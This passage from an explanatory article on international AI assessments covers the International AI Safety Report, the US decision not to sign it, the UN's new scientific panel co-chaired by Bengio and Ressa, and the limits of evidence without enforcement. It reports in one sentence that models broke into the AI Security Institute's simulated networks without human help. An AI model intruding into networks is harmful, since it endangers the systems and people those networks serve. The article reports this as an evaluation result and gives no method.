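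Some of the report dated quickly because its evidence stops at December 2025. At that time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within a year, models were breaking into the AI Security Institute's simulated networks without human help. By autumn 2026, the report's account of cyberattacks understated the problem.

The United States is missing from the list of countries that nominated the panel, although it had attended the Bletchley Park summit and backed the 2025 edition. Bengio said that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they disliked the contents or were withdrawing from international agreements in general, having left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January.

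The American withdrawal removed a government's name from the report and somewhat weakened its claim to represent everyone, but it did little practical harm. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT still helped to write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed drafts. An inspectorate would have lost access to most of the leading companies if the United States had withdrawn from it.

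### A second panel at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the membership at 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel must produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI that does not prescribe policy.

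More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The UN recorded votes against from the United States and Paraguay, and abstentions from Tunisia and Ukraine. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN had gone well beyond its remit and expertise, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

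The UN body is in some ways closer than Bengio's report to what Sunak described in October 2023, because its panel publishes the assessment. It also has a firmer legal basis, from an assembly in which every country has a vote. By contrast, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries that nominated anyone to the advisory panel for Bengio's 2026 report. But like Bengio's report, the UN body did not copy the IPCC's approval sessions, and its panel's findings do not need the UN's approval.

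At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. Bengio was now leading both of the main international assessments of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The report covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights, and child safety. Governments discussed it in Geneva the following week, and the next is due in May 2027.

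The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel overlap. Both review existing research every year, and both cover what AI can do and how well people manage its risks. In its FAQ, the UN denies that the panel duplicates other work and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but it does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which by then had appeared in two full editions, an interim one and two updates. Bengio's team addressed the overlap more directly by narrowing its own work. The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and concentrates on risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel.

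That division makes sense as long as both last. A small team under one chair can produce a technical update in a few months, while a panel with members from every region can produce an account of AI that poorer countries have more reason to trust. The General Assembly may reconsider its panel's terms in 2027. If it renews them, governments may reasonably ask why Britain's report should remain separate, especially as it still has no permanent host.

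### Whether evidence without authority changes anything

A scientific report cannot delay a release or make a company submit to inspection, and critics can fairly say that the world already had plenty of warnings in 2023. The chair's summary of the Bletchley summit gives them some support. Participants had suggested making voluntary commitments law and requiring some models to pass "gates" before release, where they would be presumed dangerous until proved safe. The summit deferred these ideas to later meetings and went ahead with the report.

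The report also has less public evidence to draw on than climate science, which has decades of measurements of temperature, ice and sea level. Much of what matters about a frontier model is known only to the company that made it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. An inspectorate could have uncovered new facts, whereas the report relies largely on what companies and outside testers choose to publish.

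Defenders of the report reply that governments will not agree on rules until they agree on the facts, and the history of climate policy partly supports them. The IPCC, which had no power over anyone, published its first assessment in 1990, within two years of its founding. The General Assembly noted the findings and decided that year to open negotiations on a climate treaty, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2024). The assessment helped to start those negotiations, but they never led to a climate inspectorate, so the precedent is much stronger evidence that a scientific report can help start talks than that it can lead to enforcement.

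AI also leaves less time for this sequence. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which mistake is worse, since that would be a policy recommendation. The case for putting evidence first is therefore strongest for the report's first edition, and each new edition makes it harder for a government to say that it is still waiting to understand the risks.

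The report's influence has been easier to trace in meetings than in law. In January 2025 the UK government sent the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee, predicting that it would become "an important resource for policymakers". Britain still has no frontier AI law that the report could have influenced. The 2026 edition was meant to inform the New Delhi summit, where the American representative rejected global governance of AI altogether. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some risk-management practices, but they do not attribute this to their own work.

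The report's influence is probably clearest at the UN. The countries at Bletchley Park intended it to inform the UN's advisory body on AI, which in 2024 recommended creating a scientific panel. That panel chose Bengio as a co-chair, and its first report warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. This closely resembles the evidence dilemma that Bengio's team described five months earlier.
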